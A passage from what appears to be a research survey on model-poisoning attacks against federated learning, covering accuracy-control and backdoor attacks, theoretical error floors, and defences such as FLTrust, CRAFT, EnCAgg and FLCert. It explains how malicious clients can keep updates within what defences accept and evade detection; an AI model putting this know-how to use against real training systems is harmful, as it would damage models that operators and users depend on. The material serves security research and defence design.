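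Baruch and colleagues set the size of the shift by estimating how far from the mean a value can lie and still become the median. With 24 malicious workers out of 50, the attacker needs two honest workers to report values further out, because 26 workers make a majority. Two is 4% of 50, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the malicious workers all report a value 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Baruch and colleagues say this value will become the median "with high probability". But only 26 of the workers are honest, and the chance that at least two of them report values beyond 1.75 standard deviations is about 28%. The mistake does limited harm to the attack, because the median still ends up among the outermost honest values.

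To isolate the effect of small shifts, Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters in every round. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to its being a harder task, on which workers' parameters differ more and so make malicious changes easier to hide.

In the CIFAR-10 attack, a fifth of the workers shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its normal value under plain averaging, 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. In the MNIST test, with 24% of the workers malicious and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average moved by only 0.36 standard deviations per round. Krum did worst because it applies the full shift whenever it picks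 a malicious update.

Backdoors needed much smaller shifts, as would be expected from the little effort needed to keep them in place. With shifts of at most about 0.2 standard deviations, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of images containing the trigger pattern under all three robust rules, compared with 7.3% under plain averaging.

LIE has been less effective in federated learning. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe its effect as insignificant when the server selects from a large pool of devices, mainly because the server then picks malicious clients less often. Clients' data also differ, which spreads their updates more widely but makes that spread harder for the attacker to estimate.

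### Small pushes that add up

A shift too small to notice in one round can still matter if the attacker repeats it. Random differences between honest updates partly cancel over time, so their accumulated effect grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the effect of a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A shift one-tenth the size of this random noise is invisible in a single round, but it has moved the model as far as the noise has after 100 rounds, and twice as far after 400.

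Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call this a time-coupled attack and prove that a large class of aggregation rules cannot stop it. The class contains every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all belong to it, because they look only at the current round. For any such method and enough clients, there is a training problem on which the expected excess loss stays at or above the order of

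δ × σ²/μ,

however long training lasts. Here δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The honest clients in this theorem all have the same data distribution, so the noise alone provides the cover. The paper describes the result as eventual divergence, but the theorem proves a lasting error, which becomes unlimited only as μ approaches zero.

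For an attacker with a target accuracy, small repeated updates can move the model only up to a limit. In the one-parameter example, a malicious client that sends −0.1 in every round moves the model down from 1, but the honest clients push back harder as it moves. The two pushes balance at 0.89, and the model stops there. Many small updates can replace a large one while the model is approaching the target, but to hold it there the attacker must offset the honest push in every round. Small updates can accumulate without much resistance only in directions that the honest data hardly constrain.

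A server that uses information from earlier rounds can better distinguish a constant malicious push from noise. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum. Averaging shrinks the honest clients' noise but leaves a consistent push at full size, so the push stands out. Their proof requires the same clients to be malicious throughout. If the malicious group can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that use earlier rounds. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) showed that attackers can use earlier rounds too, with an attack that circumvents the combination of momentum and centred clipping.

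### A floor under every aggregation rule

Averaging over time removes noise but not lasting differences between clients' data. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that if honest clients did not differ in this way, malicious ones would stand out whenever they deviated. When honest clients do differ, the server cannot always tell one with unusual data from a malicious client, which limits how small an error any algorithm can guarantee.

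Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a precise version. They describe the differences with two constants, G and H. (The paper writes B for H, and this G is unrelated to the one in FedSA's control law.) At every possible model, the honest clients' gradients must satisfy

average squared distance from their mean ≤ G² + H² × (length of the mean gradient)².

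The theorem also assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ. An algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

m/N < 1/(2 + H²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) × G² × m/(N − (2 + H²) × m).

The first condition is the breakdown point, the share of malicious clients beyond which the error can be arbitrarily large. It is one-half when H is zero and falls as H rises, which happens when clients differ more. At H² = 3 it is 20%, the default malicious share in the FMPA experiments, and at H² = 8 it is 10%, the default in the FedSA experiments. The second condition is the floor on the error. Doubling the malicious share from 10% to 20% raises this floor by a factor of 2.7 when H = 0 and by a factor of six when H² = 2.

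The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same updates. Suppose that one of ten clients has data that favour w = 0 and the other nine have data that favour w = 1, equally strongly. If the unusual client is honest and one of the others is malicious, the best model for the honest clients is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the unusual client is the malicious one, the best model is 1. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, so whatever model it chooses will be at least 0.056 off in one of them. In both cases, the malicious client sends only updates that an honest client could have sent. Allouah and colleagues use a more elaborate version, in which the groups' losses also curve at different rates, to introduce H.

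Experiments support the lower breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, giving each client images of only one digit. They tested four robust rules, each combined with a step that averages every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) cites the breakdown point as tight, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses a similar floor, proportional to the malicious share and G².

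The theorem separates the targets of an accuracy-control attack that no aggregation rule can exclude from those that a good rule can. If the target's excess loss is below the floor, a server that relies only on its clients' updates cannot guarantee that the model will stay away from it. Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the excess loss after long training. With the best possible aggregation coefficient, this limit is four times the floor, and known rules come within a larger constant factor of the floor. If the server uses such a rule, the attacker cannot reach targets above its limit. A good rule may therefore be able to exclude a 30-point drop in accuracy but not a two-point drop, although the theorem bounds loss and gives no figures for accuracy.

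The floor is a worst case over training problems and attacks, so it does not show that an attacker can reach every point below it on a particular system, let alone stop at one. It also assumes strong convexity, which neural networks violate. For them, Allouah and colleagues give a weaker version that bounds the squared length of the honest clients' mean gradient instead of the excess loss. That gradient produces v, so this version describes how strong the honest clients' push can be and still go uncorrected.

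The theorem by Allouah and colleagues covers any algorithm, but their matching upper limit assumes one gradient per client in each round. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the analysis to federated averaging with many local steps. They also separate the true number of malicious clients, m, from the number the server prepares for, written m′ here. If m′ is too low, training can diverge. If it is high enough, the floor (now for the average squared gradient) is

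G² × m′/(N − m − m′).

With 50 clients, five of them malicious, designing the defence to tolerate 20 malicious clients instead of five raises the error floor by a factor of 6.4. In the proof, the malicious clients train honestly and only have to agree with the majority. A robust aggregation rule then ignores an honest minority whose data differ, so the model converges to the wrong solution.

Trimming can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Chen, Zhang and Huang trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and a trimmed mean. When the clients' data was very uneven, accuracy was 65.6% with no trimming and 43.4% when the server trimmed enough to guard against seven malicious clients. With nearly even data, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.9%. With uneven data, the model's owner could therefore easily blame the defense for a drop of a few points that an attack caused.

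### Attacks inside the boundary

Several recent attacks, including the uncoordinated attack by Mouri and colleagues, keep their updates within the range that a defence accepts. Zhao, Shi and colleagues report that such updates lower the global model's accuracy over many rounds, although each one passes as trustworthy. In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues prove that training under their attack still converges, but to a worse model. In their experiments, accuracy gradually fell to below 50%, and the defences they tested did not detect the attack. Their attacker can overhear honest clients' models over a wireless link, which the accuracy-control papers do not assume.

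None of these attacks targets a specific accuracy. When a defence limits the attacker's influence, the global model settles where the malicious updates that get through balance the honest ones, and the attacker has to accept the resulting accuracy. FMPA instead gives up concealment when it needs precision.

How well closeness to honest updates hides an attack also depends on how the server measures closeness. Garg and colleagues trained malicious models to raise the loss on a vehicle's predicted path while keeping the models' parameters near those of an honest model. Without an attack, the average loss was between 3.0 and 3.6 under every defence. The attack raised it to 5.4 under Krum, 484 under FLTrust and into the millions under the trimmed mean. Loss Defence and LossFusion, which tested models on the server's own data, kept it at 3.0 and 3.1. Loss-function-based rejection also used such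 data, but the loss still rose to 42.

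## What the server can detect and prevent

Researchers have designed and tested most defences to keep a model from collapsing or acquiring a backdoor. The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 17 defences and 15 attacks, but none of the attacks is designed to bring the model to a set accuracy. The only direct tests against accuracy-control attacks are in the papers that introduced them. For other defences, one can only infer the likely outcome from the evidence the server examines.

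### The length of an update

Clipping is one of the oldest defences against model replacement. Sun and colleagues showed in 2019 that clipping updates and adding random noise weakens backdoors inserted this way, according to *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

Clipping has been much less effective against attacks that control the global model's accuracy. FMPA and FedSA both came close to their target accuracies despite clipping, although a tighter limit would probably have prevented FedSA's largest drops.

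A drop of a few points is harder to prevent. Suppose that a tenth of the clients are malicious and that, late in training, the average of the honest updates is a tenth as long as a typical honest update. The malicious clients can then stop the model from changing by each sending an update nine times as long as that average, in the opposite direction. These updates are slightly shorter than a typical honest update, so no length limit can separate the two.

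### Distance and direction within one round

A server that compares updates with each other has more evidence of an attack. The updates that hold down the model's performance point against the honest ones, and in FMPA and FedSA they are identical unless the attacker adds noise. But rules such as Multi-Krum still let through enough of these updates for both attacks to come close to most of their targets.

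Two recent defences try to make such comparisons more reliable. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that new rules are unnecessary. Their method, FoundationFL, keeps the median or the trimmed mean but first makes the set of updates more uniform. The server builds two extreme updates, one from the largest value that any client sent for each parameter and one from the smallest. It then measures how far each client's update is from the nearer extreme and selects the update for which this distance is greatest. It adds half as many copies of that update as there are clients, then aggregates the copies with the original updates.

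In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean raised the model's error rate to 47%. With FoundationFL the rate was 19%, about the same as plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, FoundationFL cut the success rate of the Neurotoxin backdoor under the trimmed mean from 99% to 2%. On MNIST, the error rate stayed at or below 12% even with 45% of the clients malicious.

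The method gives one client a lot of influence, though. With 100 clients, the server takes the median of 150 values for each parameter, 51 of which are the chosen client's value. If that value lies in the middle half of all the clients' values, the median equals it exactly. The server can choose a malicious client. When Fang and colleagues had the server apply the chosen update alone, the error rate reached 91% under two of the attacks. Taking the median brought it back to 6 or 7%. But if the attacker controlled more than 25 of the 100 clients and the server chose one of them, identical malicious values would form a majority. The paper's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the server produces the extra updates from clean data, which the actual method does not use.

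The second defence, CRAFT, dates from September 2026 and relies on compression, which clients often use to save bandwidth when sending updates. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) observe that honest and malicious updates respond differently to compression. The server puts every update on a common scale, compresses and decompresses it, and records five numbers. Three measure how much the update changed, one measures how many more of its entries are now close to zero, and one measures how much compression shrank the file. The server then finds the tightest group containing more than half of the clients, gives less weight to clients further from the group's centre, and takes a weighted median.

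When 9 of 25 clients were malicious and the data was evenly spread, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack and was within 1.7 points of the best in the others. Divide-and-conquer had the highest accuracy in 8, but it needed the server to supply the number of malicious clients. CRAFT averaged 75.0% accuracy across all 18 combinations, and divide-and-conquer averaged 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, CRAFT increased the server's processing time from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds per round.

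Shome and Eiers acknowledge that small shifts are hard to tell apart from honest variation, but argue that such shifts are also less likely to do much harm. This is little reassurance against an accuracy-control attacker, who may want to lower the model's accuracy by just three points. FMPA's malicious updates also come partly from ordinary gradient descent, so they may compress much like honest ones, though nobody has tested this.

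### Trusted data and trusted clients

In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on clean data and ignores every client update that points away from it. The remaining updates all point at least partly in the server's direction, so their weighted average does too. In principle, attackers therefore cannot hold the model still at a point where the server's own training would still move it, because their updates would have to cancel the honest ones.

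An attacker can still raise the error with a step that points partly in the right direction, if the step's sideways component is large enough. This may be how FedSA came within four points of all its CIFAR-10 targets under FLTrust, though Pan and colleagues do not explain the result. In tests reported in *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), FLTrust also did badly against some denial-of-service attacks. With 10% of the clients malicious, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 56% under LIE and 53% under Min-Max, compared with 81% without an attack.

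EnCAgg, published in May 2026, relies on a few clients that the server knows to be honest. The server first finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots each update as a point in that plane. It groups points that lie close together, judging closeness by the distance between two known honest clients, and keeps the group that matches those clients. Honest clients with unusual data may fall just outside this group. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server repeats the grouping with these points included so that they can connect the outlying clients to the group. The server then averages the real updates in the final group.

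| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Plain averaging | FLTrust | EnCAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| LIE, 10% malicious | 37.1 | 56.5 | 81.0 |
| Min-Max, 10% malicious | 43.3 | 53.4 | 80.6 |
| LIE, 60% malicious | 16.8 | 20.2 | 80.7 |
| Min-Max, 60% malicious | 15.6 | 19.0 | 80.4 |

EnCAgg's results with a malicious majority are impressive, since most robust rules are not designed to handle one. But the runs had only 20 clients, eight of them honest, and the server may be given the identities of up to half of the honest ones. It could average only those clients' updates. The paper does not compare EnCAgg with this simpler method, so it is unclear how much the grouping adds.

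EnCAgg should work best against a steered model when the intended drop is large, because the identical malicious updates would then create one of the two main directions of variation, much as they probably do under divide-and-conquer. If the drop is small, differences among honest updates could dominate both directions and hide the attack.

### Each client's behaviour over time

FLDetector forecasts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates do not match the forecast. This works against attackers whose updates vary erratically, but a steering attack can send very regular ones. In the one-parameter example, the malicious client sends −0.9 in every round while it holds the model at 0. Honest updates vary with the examples each client trains on, so by this test the malicious client could seem the most reliable of the ten. FedSA would be easier to catch if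 its switching term made the updates alternate between strong and weak.

The running averages that Karimireddy and colleagues use should reveal more. During a holding attack, the malicious clients' averages would point in the opposite direction from the honest clients' averages and be several times as long. But the method works only if clients return often enough for their updates to be averaged.

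In *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server assumes that nobody attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, it compares the directions of the clients' gradients for the network's last layer, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the denser one as honest. It records the mean and spread of the similarity scores in that cluster and later accepts only clients whose scores fall within the normal range.

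The tests of GShield used 50 clients, 5 to 25% of them malicious, who relabelled all their examples of one class as another. The largest gain was on a dataset of network traffic. With a quarter of the clients malicious, the model recognised 77% of the examples in the attacked class when protected by GShield, and less than 0.3% with each of four other defences. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was much smaller, 92% compared with 81 to 89%. The improvement of "43% to 65%" reported in the abstract is in percentage points and comes from a single setting.

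GShield assumes that the first training rounds are free of attacks. FMPA's malicious clients would pass these rounds without giving up anything, because they behave almost normally until the model reaches the target accuracy τ. GShield could detect the change when they start holding its accuracy down. However, honest updates resemble each other more at the start of training than at the end, so a profile built from the first rounds may no longer fit when the attack begins. The experiments lasted only 50 or 100 rounds.

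### The accuracy curve

A server with test data can also monitor the model's accuracy instead of inspecting the updates. If an accuracy-control attack begins early in training, accuracy rises normally and levels off at τ. This shape isn't suspicious, because every training curve levels off at some accuracy.

Recognising the attack would require knowing where the model's accuracy would have levelled off without it. That depends on data the server cannot access and on the server's own settings, such as the aggregation rule. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' runs without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 82% accuracy with plain averaging, 73% with Krum and 62% with the median. These gaps are larger than most of the drops that FMPA aimed for.

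An owner who retrains a model regularly can compare it with the previous version. The comparison would reveal an attack that started recently, but not one already under way when the owner trained the earlier model.

Combining the curve with the updates gives a better test. In ordinary convergence, the model stops moving because the honest updates cancel each other. In a holding attack, it stops even though most clients' updates still point in a similar direction. A server could look for this pattern without any test data, though none of the defences discussed here does so. It would have to allow for false alarms, since a single honest client with very unusual data could produce the same pattern.

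The server could also leave some clients out for a few rounds. If it excluded all the malicious ones, a model that the attack had held at a lower accuracy would start improving again. Random client selection already leaves some clients out of each round, so the server could check whether accuracy rises whenever particular clients are absent.

### A reference from separate groups

If the server trained several models on separate groups of clients, it could compare them. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains models this way but has them vote on every prediction instead. In one version, FLCert-D, the server permanently assigns each client to one group by user ID, so a malicious client can affect only one model.

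In the CIFAR-10 setting, 100 clients are split into 20 groups of about five, and each group trains its own model. If ten clients are malicious and the server assigns clients at random, about 12 groups should contain no malicious clients. The server could test all 20 models on its own data and might find that some level off at a much lower accuracy than the rest. The attacker could hide this only by letting the affected models match the clean ones, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. With 20 malicious clients, only about six groups would be clean, and the server might mistake the lower accuracy for normal.

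The comparison is crude. Uneven data will make the groups differ even without an attack, and each group's model, trained on only a twentieth of the data, will be less accurate than one trained on everything. The clean groups' accuracy is therefore a minimum for what joint training should achieve. If a joint model trained on all 100 clients did no better, the owner would have good reason to investigate. If it did somewhat better, an attack could still have lowered its accuracy by a few points.

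### What a certificate guarantees

FLCert's vote has a proven guarantee that holds for any attack, including accuracy control. Suppose that, without malicious clients, 400 of 500 models choose the correct label for an image and 60 choose the runner-up. In the worst case, each malicious client moves one vote from the correct label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 340 votes, so fewer than 170 malicious clients cannot change the prediction. In general, the guarantee covers a number of malicious clients equal to half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

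Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the models are guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of malicious clients. With 1,000 clients, 500 groups and MNIST data spread evenly among the clients, FLCert-D had a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients, so no attack by that many clients can push accuracy on those test images below 81%. When the data was spread less evenly, certified accuracy was about 74%.

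The certificate does not rule out small drops in accuracy. An ordinary MNIST model reached about 95% in Fang and colleagues' tests, so an attacker aiming for 85% or 90% would stay within the certificate's limit. But that limit describes the worst case, and an attack that precisely controls one model might have little effect on a vote among 500.

Even if all the models agree, the guarantee covers at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups. This gives the following limits for the four main settings:

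| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Most malicious clients the guarantee can cover | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| Smartphone activity | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.3% |

In practice the guarantee fails earlier for many inputs because the models rarely all agree. As the Reddit figure shows, the guarantee offers little protection to a system with very many clients unless the server also trains very many models. Using more groups leaves less data for each model, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

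A second version, FLCert-P, draws each group at random and lets groups overlap. On MNIST its limit is slightly higher, at about 29% of clients. But the server has to estimate the vote from a sample of the possible groups, and with only 15 or 20 groups the estimate was too imprecise to certify security against even one malicious client.

CRFL gives a much weaker guarantee but trains only one model. After each round, the server clips the whole global model, rather than individual updates, and adds random noise. To make a prediction, it creates many noisy copies of the final model and combines their outputs by vote. The proof compares the models trained with and without the attack. Clipping limits the difference between them and the noise helps mask it, so the vote stays the same if the difference is small enough.

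CRFL's certificate covers only attacks in which all the malicious clients insert a backdoor in the same round, change their training data by a limited amount, and then behave honestly. In FMPA and FedSA, malicious clients send arbitrary updates round after round, so the guarantee does not apply, however few clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues object more generally that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, so they set CRFL's certified accuracy to zero as soon as one client is malicious.

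### Which attacks the defences have faced

The papers on these six defences do not report a test in which the attacker aims for a set accuracy.

| Defence | What the server needs | Malicious share in the main tests | What the attacks aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationFL | An honest majority | 20% | Denial of service and backdoors |
| CRAFT | An honest majority with similar data | 36% | Denial of service |
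| EnCAgg | A few clients known to be honest | 10% and 60% | Denial of service |
| GShield | First rounds without an attack | 5–25% | Mistaking one class for another |
| FLCert | Many separate models | Varied | Denial of service and backdoors |
| CRFL | An attack of limited size in one round | Varied | Backdoors |

A defence that works against denial of service may not stop attacks that do less damage. It can prevent a collapse but still accept enough malicious updates to lower the model's accuracy by three percentage points, and it would pass a test that compares a final accuracy of 80% with one of 20%. EnCAgg and CRAFT have also been tested against attackers who adapted to them, and both kept working, with some loss of accuracy.

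### When the server cannot see individual updates

Most of these defences conflict with privacy. As Raj and colleagues note, a server cannot inspect individual clients' updates under secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum. FoundationFL, CRAFT, EnCAgg, GShield, FLTrust and FLDetector all need the individual updates, so none of them works with standard secure aggregation.

With secure aggregation, the server can still track the global model's accuracy, because it still has that model. CRFL also works, because it changes only the aggregated model. FLCert is compatible if each group uses plain averaging, because the server then needs only each group's total. But small groups undermine the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide. In the MNIST setting, groups average two clients, and in a group of two, either client could work out the other's update by subtracting its own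 from the total.

Cryptography can restore some of the server's ability to check hidden updates. A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is no longer than an agreed limit without revealing the update. Honest clients shorten their updates where necessary to meet the limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof.

Requiring each client to prove that its update's norm is within a limit restores the protection of norm clipping and prevents a single client from replacing the model with one very large update. The server cannot learn from the proof which way an update points, how far it lies from the others, or whether it fits the client's history. An attacker whose updates stay within the limit can therefore hold the model at the same points as under ordinary clipping. The attacker also knows the exact limit, because every client needs it to construct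 the proof.

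## Whether deployed systems meet the attacks' conditions

Most experiments on accuracy control give the attacker 10% to 20% of the clients. The malicious clients take part in nearly every round, so they see nearly every global model. They follow a common plan, and their data usually resemble the other clients' data. Whether a real system meets these conditions depends mostly on its type. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) distinguishes two types. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of clients, such as phones, and the server selects a small fraction of them in each round. Cross-silo systems have between two and about 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

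| Condition | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% of clients are malicious | Hundreds of devices in a small system, over 100 million in the largest | One or two members out of ten |
| Malicious clients are in most rounds | Only if the malicious share or the rounds are large | Yes |
| The attacker sees every global model | Only in rounds that include a malicious client | Yes |
| Malicious clients coordinate | Requires a hidden network of devices, or fake clients | Unnecessary if one member is enough |
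| Their data resemble the honest clients' | Plausible if the attacker pools data from many phones | Doubtful, since each institution has its own customers or patients |

### The cost of controlling enough phones

Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations when Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote, so controlling 10% of them would take 100 million phones. At $25 each, the figure they use, buying that many would cost $2.5 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or build one by compromising a popular app. Either way, the malicious software would have to escape antivirus tools and Android's device checks, and engineers would have to adapt it whenever the app changed. An attacker with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could reach so many phones through the app could probably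 control the server too.

For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, in which the attacker sends arbitrary updates, and at 0.1% for data poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the training data but the device still trains and reports normally. All the attacks that control accuracy are model poisoning. Both limits are informed judgements rather than measurements, based on surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

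A fixed percentage also can't suit systems of every size. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, but in a system of 10,000 it is one. An attacker could gain a 10% share of the smaller system by adding about 1,100 phones, for less than $30,000. The cost argument is therefore strong for Gboard but much weaker for an app with a few thousand users.

### Tests with very few malicious clients

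Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of poisoning with 34,000 simulated clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. With plain averaging, they report these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
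| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the common belief that a single malicious client can prevent training from converging. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

The conclusion also conflicts with the paper's own description of the threat. Shejwalkar and colleagues call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant, for the same commercial reasons that the FMPA paper gave two years later. But the table shows losses of about the same size from model poisoning, between 4 and 10 points.

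Another problem is that the paper measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack. Under plain averaging, the malicious client multiplies its update by a number such as 10^20, and one such update ruins the model. The reported accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well the model was doing before the server first selected a malicious client. With 0.01% malicious clients and 50 clients selected per round, the server selects a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. The chance that this happens at least once in the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST experiment is about 92%. After such a selection, the final model would be useless, although an owner who tested it could go back to an earlier version.

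The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at the practical shares of malicious clients reduced accuracy by more than one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the clients malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm clipping fell by less than five points. A loss of that size could satisfy an attacker who wants a slightly worse model, but these attacks were designed to do maximum damage and had no way to stop at a chosen accuracy.

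### Fake clients and independent malware

An attacker can gain a large share of the clients more cheaply by using fake ones, as MPAF and PoisonedFL do. Fake clients are also easy to coordinate because they all run on the attacker's machines. But they have no real users' data, which an accuracy-control attacker needs to measure the model's accuracy, and the operator may detect them when it verifies clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep out fake accounts. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of them, the company should fix its verification before deploying federated learning.

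Even at a low cost per client, an attacker would need many fake clients to make up a significant share of a large system. Fake clients add to the total, so reaching 10% of a system with a billion genuine phones would take about 111 million fakes.

Mouri and colleagues describe a scenario in which malicious clients do not communicate with each other. Malware spreads through malicious apps or software updates, detects that a phone takes part in federated learning and changes its model updates before they leave the device. The attack needs no command server, which firewalls might detect and whose loss could end the attack. Their XFED attack shows that denial of service does not require coordination. With only 5% of the clients malicious, it defeated five defences on MNIST, including FLAME and FoolsGold.

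Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. But most of their tests assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which is 2,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. The two groups mainly disagree about how many phones an attacker can infect, and Mouri and colleagues do not estimate that number. They cite Android malware such as Triada and Joker to show that hidden infections are possible, but these programs did not attack federated learning.

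If infected phones couldn't communicate, controlling the global model's accuracy would be harder than denial of service. The malware could carry a target model, so every infected phone would push the global model in the same direction. But the right amplification factor depends on how many infected phones the server selects in a round, which a phone would not know. Each phone would also have little data for measuring accuracy. With 50 examples, at the low end of the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider typical, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. An attacker could include test data in the malware, but XFED has no target accuracy and doesn't address either problem.

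### What random selection does to steering

If a share p of all clients is malicious and the server selects N clients at random, the chance that a round contains no malicious client is about (1 − p)^N. With 1% of clients malicious and 25 selected per round, this is 78%, so the attacker can observe and correct the model in only about 22% of rounds. It can't track the model in the other rounds by studying the copy on its own phone, because the version an app uses is normally separate from the one in training.

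In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker sets the model to 0 whenever the server selects a malicious client. In every other round, honest training closes a tenth of the distance to 1. The last column of the table shows the effect on steering, measured as the model's average position over a long run.

| Malicious share of all clients | Clients selected per round | Rounds with no malicious client | Average position (target 0) |
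|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 25 | 7% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 25 | 78% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 95% | 0.66 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 99.5% | 0.95 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 61% | 0.13 |

When 1% of clients are malicious, the model is often far from its average position. There is an 8% chance that the next ten rounds include no malicious client, and ten rounds are enough for the model to climb from 0 to 0.65. An attacker could aim below 0 to correct the average, but it could not prevent the swings, because it doesn't know when the server will next select one of its clients. An owner watching the accuracy would see sudden drops followed by recoveries instead of the smooth curve that accuracy-control attackers want.

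Missed rounds also leave gaps in the series of global models that FMPA and FedSA use for their estimates. Neither method, as published, includes a procedure for cases where most of the series is missing.

The last row of the table shows that random selection protects less when rounds are large. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, production systems can select up to 5,000 clients at once. At that size, if 0.01% of clients are malicious, 39% of rounds include at least one of them. But under plain averaging, a single malicious client among 5,000 has to multiply its intended shift by 5,000, which norm clipping prevents. Over many rounds, malicious clients send 0.01% of the updates regardless of round size. With clipping, they can therefore keep the model only at points where the average honest update is shorter than about a ten-thousandth of the length limit. Attackers can thus cause almost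 no lasting drop in accuracy, which is a better argument for the safety of very large systems than the plain-averaging results.

### Results under random selection

Most published tests with random client selection still put malicious clients in nearly every round. Chen and colleagues selected 25 clients per round from a population that was one-fifth malicious, so only about one round in 260 had no malicious clients. Of their tests, only the one with 1% malicious clients should have had long gaps between rounds that included one, which is why its reported precision is doubtful. The PoisonedFL experiments selected about 144 clients per round from a population that was 17% fake, so a round without fake clients was practically impossible.

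Mouri and colleagues describe a simulation of 50,000 clients with 500 selected per round. If 20% of clients were malicious, about 95% of rounds would have between 16% and 24% malicious clients, so every round would include attackers. XFED did more damage in this simulation than in a smaller test where all 100 clients took part. On Purchase with Multi-Krum, it lowered accuracy by 40 points, compared with 17 in the smaller test.

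These results need confirmation. For Purchase, the accuracies without an attack are exactly 0.25 points higher in the large test than in the small one under all ten aggregation rules and defences. Separate training runs are very unlikely to differ by the same amount all ten times, so the researchers may not have measured the two sets independently. The paper also gives the number of clients in the Purchase test as 50,000 in one place and 10,000 in another.

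The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes every client in every round, so it doesn't test client selection. When the researchers varied the malicious share, they used 10%, 20% and 48% of 50 clients. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about phone networks, but it shows how much the defences depend on clients having similar data. With evenly spread data, five defences kept average accuracy at about 80% or higher under model poisoning. With uneven data, only FLTrust did, while divide-and-conquer and norm clipping averaged around 66%. Real clients' data usually differ, so tests with even data probably overstate how well these defences work in practice.

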